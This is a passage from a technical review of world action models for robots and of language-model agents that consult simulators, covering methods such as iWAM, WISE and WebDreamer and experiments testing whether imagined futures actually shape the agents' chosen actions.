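Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern on different benchmarks. They trained two pairs of policies, and in each pair only one policy's action network could read the generated future. Reading it raised success by 16.14% and 14.93% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes camera angles, lighting, object layouts and other conditions. On familiar tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, it lowered success by 2.33% and 4.00%.

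### One pass instead of a whole video

Generating a video takes many passes through a large network, so Kapoor and colleagues designed iWAM (implicit world action model) to give the action network information about one particular future without generating it. The method relies on flow matching, which links each noise vector to one future. The same observation and noise always produce the same video, and running the process backwards from a video recovers its noise.

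Suppose a robot can push a cup 10 cm to the left or to the right, and the noise is a single number. Negative numbers lead to a video of the cup going left, and positive numbers to a video of it going right. The noise therefore already determines which video the network will generate, but an ordinary flow-matching network doesn't predict that video in its first pass. During training, the noise was drawn independently of the demonstrations, so pure noise carries no information about which video to predict, and the network predicts the average of them all. If left and right are equally common, the average shows the cup staying where it is.

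iWAM's video network therefore learns to take large steps. Its training requires one long step to end where two steps of half the length would, and it learns to do this in both directions, from noise to video and from video to noise. A single pass from the noise −0.8 can then contain information about the cup going left. The action network reads the activations from inside this pass, and the program never completes the video.

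The action network also has to be trained with noise that matches each demonstration. For a demonstration in which the cup goes left, the program first runs the video backwards through the network to find its noise, perhaps −0.8. It then passes −0.8 forward through the network and trains the action network to output the demonstrated push to the left. If the program drew the noise at random instead, half the draws would represent a push to the right, even though the demonstrated push was to the left. The action network would learn to ignore the activations when choosing a direction. When the robot runs, there is no demonstration to match, so random noise is enough.

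The experiments support both parts of this explanation. A version that used random noise in training, with an ordinary video network, succeeded less than 3% of the time in the DROID simulation. Generating the complete video from random noise didn't solve the problem either, because the action network's training error stayed high. But on LIBERO, the random version did as well as the video-first policy. LIBERO's demonstrations are much more alike, so a random future is usually close to the demonstrated one.

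iWAM itself succeeded 93.3% of the time in the DROID simulation. A faster variant reached 91.7% in simulation and 85.0% on the real robot, with about a sixth of the video-first policy's delay. Its lead over that policy on the real robot amounts to three successes in 60 attempts, so the two are about equal. Information about a specific future therefore seems to matter in unfamiliar environments, but a finished video does not.

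iWAM doesn't produce a finished video that someone could use as an explanation. An engineer could complete the video from the noise the robot used, which would show the future that the activations are supposed to represent. But the action network did not receive those frames, and a single pass may represent the future only roughly. To test whether the video matches the activations, an experimenter could keep the camera image fixed, switch to a noise vector that produces a video of the cup moving the other way, and see whether the robot's push also changes direction.

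### Disturbing the imagined frames

The scores so far compare policies that were trained separately. In the interventions mentioned at the start, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the imagined future inside a trained policy. They used two policies, one with the joint design and one in which video and actions influence each other in both directions.

Both policies represent the future as two blocks of latent numbers, one for an earlier period and one for a later period. The experimenters either mixed fixed noise into the blocks, at up to half strength, or swapped the blocks so that the later period came first. They measured how much the predicted actions changed and how often the robot still succeeded.

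| Change to the imagined future | Effect on actions | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise, familiar or altered scenes | Under 1% | No substantial change |
| Reversed order, familiar tasks | 2.30–2.41% | Falls by 6.08–11.08% |
| Reversed order, altered scenes | 12.79–14.36% | Falls by 24.24–32.37% |

The reversal shows that these policies use the generated future when they act. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the order of events and largely tolerate errors in the exact content. The claim about order has better support than the claim about content.

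A joint policy removes noise from the video and the actions at the same time, so it is trained on partly noisy videos throughout. Its tolerance of added noise is therefore unsurprising. The noise also left part of the original content in place, and the network may have recovered the rest. The noise test can't show how a policy would respond to a different kind of change, such as a video in which the cup clearly ends up on the wrong shelf.

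Noise is a weak control for how unfamiliar the reversed futures were, because the network had often received noisy futures in training but presumably never reversed ones. Part of the reversal's effect could therefore come from unfamiliar input. But this would not easily explain why the same reversal changed actions about six times as much in altered scenes as in familiar ones. It seems more likely that the policies depend more on the imagined future when the current frame looks unfamiliar.

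### Reading the video as the robot's reason

Suppose a robot has to put a mug in a cupboard. It generates a video of the door opening and then the mug going in. When it moves, it opens the door first. If it works like the policies Tang and colleagues tested, the order of events in the video probably contributed to that choice, especially in a kitchen unlike those in its training data. In a familiar kitchen, it might do nearly the same thing even if the video showed the events in the wrong order.

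The grip is harder to explain. The robot imagined taking the mug by its handle, but that may not be why it did so. It could have chosen the grip from the current camera image, and the action network might not use the handle in the video. I2A similarly played well with rollouts in which boxes disappeared or appeared twice. A mistake in the video is also weak evidence of a mistake in the robot's decision. If the imagined mug changes colour on its way to the cupboard, the robot may still put the real one in the right place.

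To test whether the video influences the robot's grip, an experimenter could generate many videos from the same camera image and pick one in which the gripper holds the mug by the rim. This video should resemble the action network's usual input because it comes from the robot's own generator. If the robot then reaches for the rim, the video influenced its grip. If it still takes the handle, the video did not influence its grip, unless another route from the current image produced the same choice.

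### Sampling several futures and choosing one

A world action model can also be used as a planner, which makes its videos action-selecting rollouts. The program generates several videos from the same observation, each paired with an action chunk, then scores the videos and carries out the actions paired with the best one.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built Fast-WAM, measured how much such a choice could help. They used Cosmos Policy, a world action model with an output, called a value head, that estimates the return. At each of 48 decisions in simulated kitchen tasks, they generated 16 candidates and restored the simulator to the same state before trying each one. They ran each candidate's first 16 actions, then let the policy continue until the task succeeded or time ran out.

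Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. An oracle that always chose a successful candidate when there was one succeeded 79.2% of the time. All of this gain came from 6 of the 48 decisions. At the other 42, either every candidate succeeded or every candidate failed, so the choice made no difference. At the 6 decisions where it did, only 17.7% of the candidates succeeded.

The researchers then tried three scores that a robot could use without knowing the outcomes. The value head and a vision-language model that judged whether the predicted image showed progress both reached 66.7%. A measure of similarity between the current and predicted images reached 68.8%. None beat random choice. In a second test, with 64 decisions from all stages of the tasks, random choice reached 50.2% and the oracle 59.4%. The value head reached 51.6%, about a seventh of the oracle's gain over random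 choice, and the other two scores were slightly below random choice.

These results seem to suggest either that the videos don't show the difference between good and bad actions or that the scores don't capture it. Both explanations assume that the oracle's gain was achievable.

### How much of the oracle's gain was luck

Gao, Cao and colleagues point out in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) that the oracle also benefits from luck after the candidate's actions. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and each succeeds half the time depending on later random choices. If the program tries each once, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The oracle will appear to raise success from 50% to nearly 100%, although choosing one candidate over another makes no difference.

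Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on three kitchen tasks and found a similar gain, from 46.1% to 58.3%. They then continued each candidate several times with different random choices. A selector that used three outcomes for each candidate to pick the best one for a fourth achieved only 9% of the oracle's apparent gain. Almost all the variation between candidates (98%) changed when the later random choices changed.

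Three outcomes measure a candidate's quality only roughly, so this figure may be too low. On LIBERO-Plus, Gao and colleagues ran each candidate 17 times and estimated that between 24% and 52% of the oracle's gain was real for Cosmos Policy. For two other models, including Fast-WAM, the range was roughly one third to two thirds. Much of the gain that the scores missed in the earlier study was therefore probably unavailable to any score, so their poor results are weaker evidence against the imagined futures than they seemed.

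The candidates were also nearly identical. After 16 steps, the gripper's position typically differed by less than half a centimetre, so even a perfect judge of the videos would have had little to choose from. Gao and colleagues created more distinct candidates by shifting the policy's planned motion by about 2, 5 or 10 cm in one of six directions. Shifts of 10 cm lowered the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. But using earlier trials to choose the best candidate now beat the policy's own action by up to 16 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when they tested the choice on new trials.

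### Information that the value head misses

Gao and colleagues used these candidates to test whether the imagined futures show which action will work. They trained linear probes, like those in the Sokoban research, to predict success from the network's activations for the future frames. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the candidates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

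Across 11 conditions in the simulated kitchens, the average correlation was 0.19 for imagined futures, 0.15 for real ones, and 0.01 for the value head. The imagined futures therefore contained some information about which candidate would succeed, about as much as a similar probe found in images of what really happened. The correlation was low for both imagined and real futures, so most of the differences between candidates remained unpredictable.

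The probe might have read the planned action from those activations instead of the action's predicted result. To check this, the researchers trained another probe on the part of the network that represents the action. In a larger set of conditions, this probe reached a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the probe of the future frames. The future frames still had a correlation of 0.11 after the researchers removed what the action probe could explain, while the action activations had only 0.02 after the reverse test.

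After further training, the value head could tell situations that led to success from those that led to failure with a score of up to 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That mostly requires recognising whether a task is going well, not whether moving the gripper 5 cm to the left would be better than moving it 5 cm to the right. The activations just before the value head's output had a correlation of 0.11 with the real ranking, but this correlation nearly disappeared in the output itself.

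An explanation based on the winning video can therefore be wrong. Suppose a planner uses the value head to choose between two futures, one in which the gripper reaches the stove's knob and one in which it misses. The planner picks the first, and a viewer concludes that it did so because the gripper reached the knob. The viewer may be right about which action is better, but the value head's rankings have almost no relation to success, so reaching the knob probably didn't decide the choice. As with some of the Sokoban probes, the network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

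Gao and colleagues used the information in a new selector with two parts. The first predicts whether the policy's own action will fail. If it predicts failure, the program generates a future for each of 12 shifted versions of the action, and the second part ranks the versions using a readout of those futures. Otherwise the robot carries out the original action. The selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on tasks it was trained on, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on new tasks.

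Some of the improvement is possible without imagined futures. On the training tasks, a simpler ranker given only the current state and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 percentage points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full ranker. A robot could display the imagined future of its chosen action even though most of the benefit came from learning which direction usually helps in that kind of situation. To test whether the full ranker relies on the imagined futures, an experimenter could swap those of two shifted actions and see whether the ranking changes with them.

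### Do the action and the video show the same motion?

A generated video can show a successful grasp even though the commands paired with it would push the object away. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a banana stayed near the gripper in the video but moved away from it in reality. The paper's selector, WISE, checks for such mismatches before the robot moves.

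WISE uses a separate inverse-dynamics model, trained on demonstrations, to infer a robot's commands from the imagined video. It then compares these commands with the ones the world action model proposes. The consistency score is the mean of two scores. The first, for continuous movements, is e^(−L), where L is the average difference between the commands, measured in standard deviations. The second is the fraction of steps at which the two sets of commands match on whether the gripper is open or closed. For example, if L is 0.5 and the gripper commands match on 30 of 32 steps, the two scores are 0.61 and 0.94, and the consistency score is 0.77.

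The program adds this to a score for smooth, physically possible commands and another for progress in the last imagined frame, then picks the best of four candidates. In RoboLab, a set of simulated tasks, this selection method raised success from 6.0% to 24.0%. Selecting by consistency alone gave 16.0%, and by progress alone 20.0%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the combined score beat progress alone by only two successes. On LIBERO, with 2,000 attempts and a different world action model, the full selector raised success from 75.1% to 78.3%.

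Some related methods compare one imagined future with several alternatives, or two camera views of the same future. *World-Coherent Decoding* (Zhang, Ito et al., 2026) compares the imagined future with what the cameras record after the robot acts. This comparison comes too late for that decision, so the method uses it to train a small network that predicts the error from features available while the video is being generated. In later decisions, the robot prefers candidates with a low predicted error and a stable action-generation process. On difficult RoboTwin scenes, this raised the success rate from 55.80% to 60.90% for a model that had seen few such scenes in training.

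WISE's consistency score tests whether the commands match the video, while Zhang and colleagues' method tests whether what the video shows is likely to happen. Neither measures progress on the task. A candidate in which the arm barely moves could do well on both, which is one reason WISE includes a separate score for progress.

A mismatch between the video and the robot's commands is a good reason to doubt the video as an explanation, because the robot is about to do something else. A match is much weaker evidence that the video influenced the action. If engineers restored Fast-WAM's video output, for example, the video and the commands would both come from the same features of the current frame. The video could closely match the commands and correctly predict what happens, but replacing every imagined frame with noise would not change the commands.

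## Language-model agents that can consult a simulator

An agent built on a language model can get its predictions from a separate program called a world model, which it calls as a tool, as it might call a search engine. For example, an agent considering whether to click a button on a shopping site can send the page and the proposed click to the world model, which returns the expected result as text or an image without changing the real page.

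The world model is often a language model too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys world models that describe the next state in text. Text rollouts are especially easy to alter because both people and programs can edit the text.

Engineers connect the simulator to the agent in two ways. In the first, outside code simulates several candidate actions, scores the results and carries out the action with the best score, which makes the rollouts action-selecting. In the second, the agent receives the simulated outcome and decides what to do with it, so the rollout is a conditioning rollout. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) allows both. Its agent simulates a series of tool calls and revises its plan, and then either a language model or a fixed algorithm picks the final version.

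### Code that picks the best simulated page

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an early example of the first arrangement. A language model proposes several actions and discards those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action, a world model describes how the page would change. GPT-4o then scores the predicted page 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages each action's scores over several simulations and carries out the action with the highest average. Simulating first is useful on the web because an agent often can't undo a real action, such as submitting an order.

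PlaNet adds up predicted rewards, but WebDreamer's scorer is a language model that also reads the current page and the agent's earlier actions, so it could give a sensible-looking action a high score regardless of the prediction. Gu and colleagues tested this by having the scorer rate actions without any simulation. On shopping tasks, the resulting agent did only slightly better than one that acted without planning, and much worse than the full WebDreamer.

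They also tried different world models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

| World model | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no planning) | 26.0 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.0 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.0 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Dreamer-7B | 35.0 | 24.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 |

Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million web interactions. The three benchmarks have only 100, 104 and 233 tasks, so a gap of one or two points means little. But Dreamer-7B and GPT-4o gave the best results on all three, which suggests that the content of the predictions affected the choices.

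WebDreamer did best when it simulated only one step ahead. In longer simulations, the language model generated clicks on things that did not exist on the predicted page. Most of the candidate actions then seemed to lead to success, so the scores no longer separated them.

In *MLE-World* (2026), a language model predicts what will happen when a machine-learning program runs. The search code scores candidate programs by the predicted probability of a clean run, then uses the model's confidence to decide whether to run the chosen program.

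*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this kind of selection in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. When the simulator was given every player's orders, the agent gained more territory when it had more candidate moves to choose from. Without the other players' orders, the same simulator brought almost no gain. In that case, the rollouts still selected the action but left out much of what determined its result.

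### A simulator the agent can ignore

In the second arrangement, no code forces the agent to act on a prediction. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), for example, gives the agent a description of several imagined steps and instructs it to reflect on them before choosing its next action.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) studied whether agents benefit from being able to consult a simulator. The study tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that can read text and images. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

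Four tasks required actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a 3D room, moving blocks with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these, the program tried out proposed actions in a copy of the environment, which served as the simulator. Its predictions were accurate, so a poor world model can't explain any failure to benefit from them. The other tasks were four sets of multiple-choice questions about images, mostly on spatial relations. For those, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that sometimes produced confusing frames.

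Qian and colleagues ran each model without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with instructions to use it before every action. The table shows average success on the four action tasks. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the model called the simulator at least once when it had the option.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Episodes with a call (optional) |
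|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 20.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22.1% |

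With the optional simulator, six models did worse, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models did slightly better. The abstract reports a drop of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. Some results on individual tasks improved, including GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake, which rose from 77% to 89%.

On the image questions, the optional simulator changed average accuracy by at most one point. The two Llama models called it on more than a third of the questions. The other models called it on fewer than 10%, and GPT-5 never called it.

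Requiring simulation lowered every model's average on the action tasks, but part of the drop may come from the test's 15-turn limit, because each simulation seems to have used a turn. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it made an average of 12.3 simulator calls in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real moves. Limiting only real moves would have been a fairer test of whether simulations help. The turn limit also affects the finding that episodes with more calls succeeded less often, and difficult episodes may also have prompted more calls.

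### Answers that changed without a simulation

Qian and colleagues also compared the model's results on each episode with and without access to the simulator. They counted the simulator as helping if the model failed without access and succeeded with it, and as hurting if the reverse happened. On the action tasks, the simulator generally hurt more often than it helped.

Their figures show that this count can't isolate the effect of a simulation, because outcomes change even when the model doesn't call the simulator. On one set of image questions, GPT-5 never called the simulator when it had access, yet 6.9% of its answers went from wrong to right and 6.5% went from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called it in 0.3% of navigation episodes, but the outcome changed between success and failure in 31% of all episodes.

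These changes must have come mostly from something else. The instructions described the simulator in only one condition, and repeated runs can also vary for other reasons. Comparing the two conditions measures the effect of offering a simulator, which includes the effect of describing it.

### Poor queries, misread outcomes and unstable use

To explain the results, Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest by comparing the logs with and without simulator access. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on the main reason in about 82% of the 60 cases. This shows that its labels were similar to people's, but not that the labeled reasons caused the outcomes.

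Qian and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. The first is poor queries. Agents simulated when there was no need, failed to simulate when it would have helped, or sent vague requests. They also tended to simulate only their first guess. If the question is which way a chair moved between two pictures, and the agent asks the video generator to show it moving left, the generator will probably produce a convincing video of that, whichever way the chair really moved. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing each with the evidence. However, their own instructions for the image questions include an example request for a single guess about a chair.

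The second failure is misreading the outcome. This was especially common on the image questions, where vague requests led to ambiguous videos that confused the model further.

Third, agents used the simulator's answers inconsistently. On the action tasks, they often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without progress. Some gave little weight to a simulation and became more confident in their original, incorrect belief. According to the abstract, agents misused predictions about 15% of the time.

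### Two logs from the same page

A log can wrongly suggest that an agent used a simulation, or that it didn't. Suppose two agents each have to change the delivery address of an order. Both propose to click "Edit order" and use a simulator to predict the result. The first agent's simulation predicts that the click will cancel the order, but the agent clicks anyway. The second agent's simulation predicts that an address form will open, and the agent clicks.

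The first agent seems to have ignored its simulation, and the second seems to have followed it. To check, an experimenter returns each agent to the moment when the prediction arrived, swaps in the other agent's prediction, and samples the next action many times. The results might look like this:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in the log | The order is cancelled | An address form opens |
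| Clicks with that prediction | 60% | 97% |
| Clicks with the other prediction | 95% | 97% |

The warning lowered the first agent's probability of clicking by 35 percentage points, although it still clicked this time. The second agent had already decided to click, so the prediction made no difference.

The experimenter should replace the prediction with one that favours a different action. Removing it would be a weaker test, because an agent that expects a form to open may click 97% of the time with or without a prediction that confirms this, yet might still stop if warned. As a control, the experimenter could reword the original prediction without changing its meaning.

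The replacement should also concern something the agent can't see. If the simulator's output describes a visible hole in the ice as safe, a sensible agent might reject that output even if it normally relies on simulations. The page a button opens is a better test subject because the agent hasn't seen it yet.

An agent's explanation of its choice can't replace this test. When simulation was compulsory, Qian and colleagues told the models to explain their actions based on the simulation results. The Sokoban instructions included a sample explanation: "The simulated path is correct, so I will execute the same moves." A model could write such a sentence whether or not the simulation affected its choice.

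### Training agents to use simulations

The April 2026 survey *Agentic World Modeling* describes when to simulate and how to use the result as open problems. Qian and colleagues had suggested training as one solution. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that operate Android phones. Their simulator writes code for the predicted next screen and renders it as a screenshot. The agent can call the simulator while reasoning and then continue with the screenshot as input.

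The larger agent completed 39.8% of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark. Without this training, the same language model completed 22.4%, or 28.7% when it proposed actions, simulated them and selected one. But the simulator also supplied every new screen during training, so the agent may have learned a better policy from simulated experience, as Dreamer does, in addition to learning to use simulations when it acts.

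Another test removed the agent's written reasoning, and success fell to 34.6%. This doesn't isolate the effect of the simulations, because the agent calls the simulator within that reasoning and so lost both.

During training, the number of simulator calls per task fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 while the average reward rose. Han and Qian conclude that the agent learned to save simulation for difficult decisions. However, part of the reward depended directly on the number of calls. For successful attempts, this part was 1 for no calls, 0.5 for the average number and 0.1 for twice the average, all multiplied by a weight of 0.1. Failed attempts received a larger penalty if they made fewer calls than average. As successes became more common, the reward increasingly favoured fewer calls, so the decline doesn't by itself show that the agent became more selective.

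Han and Qian present a more suggestive log. The agent needs to click on a search bar and simulates a click too far to the right. The predicted screen doesn't change, so the agent simulates a click further left, which activates the search bar, and then makes that click for real. This change of plan is better evidence that the agent used the simulation than a simulation that confirmed its first plan would be, although the agent might also have corrected its aim by looking again at the original screen.

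Other work trains the model to make the predictions itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the January study as a reason to train models to predict the environment from an early stage. In *WMLLM* (2026), an agent that solves optimization problems must predict the result of its proposed solution before trying it, and the size of its prediction error affects its reward. This encourages accurate predictions, but an agent could choose a solution, predict its result correctly, and never use the prediction to reconsider its choice.

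Nobody appears to have published a test that changes a separate simulator's output and measures whether a language-model agent's next action changes. Qian and colleagues compared agents that had no access to the simulator, could use it or had to use it, but they did not change what it returned. The closest experiment replaced imagined frames in Agima, but Agima draws its own predictions, and the experiment measured success over whole episodes rather than changes in the next action. With Han and Qian's agent, an experimenter could replace the simulated screenshot of the failed click with one in which the search bar is active. If the agent then clicked on its first, mistaken point, the simulated screen would have determined where it clicked.
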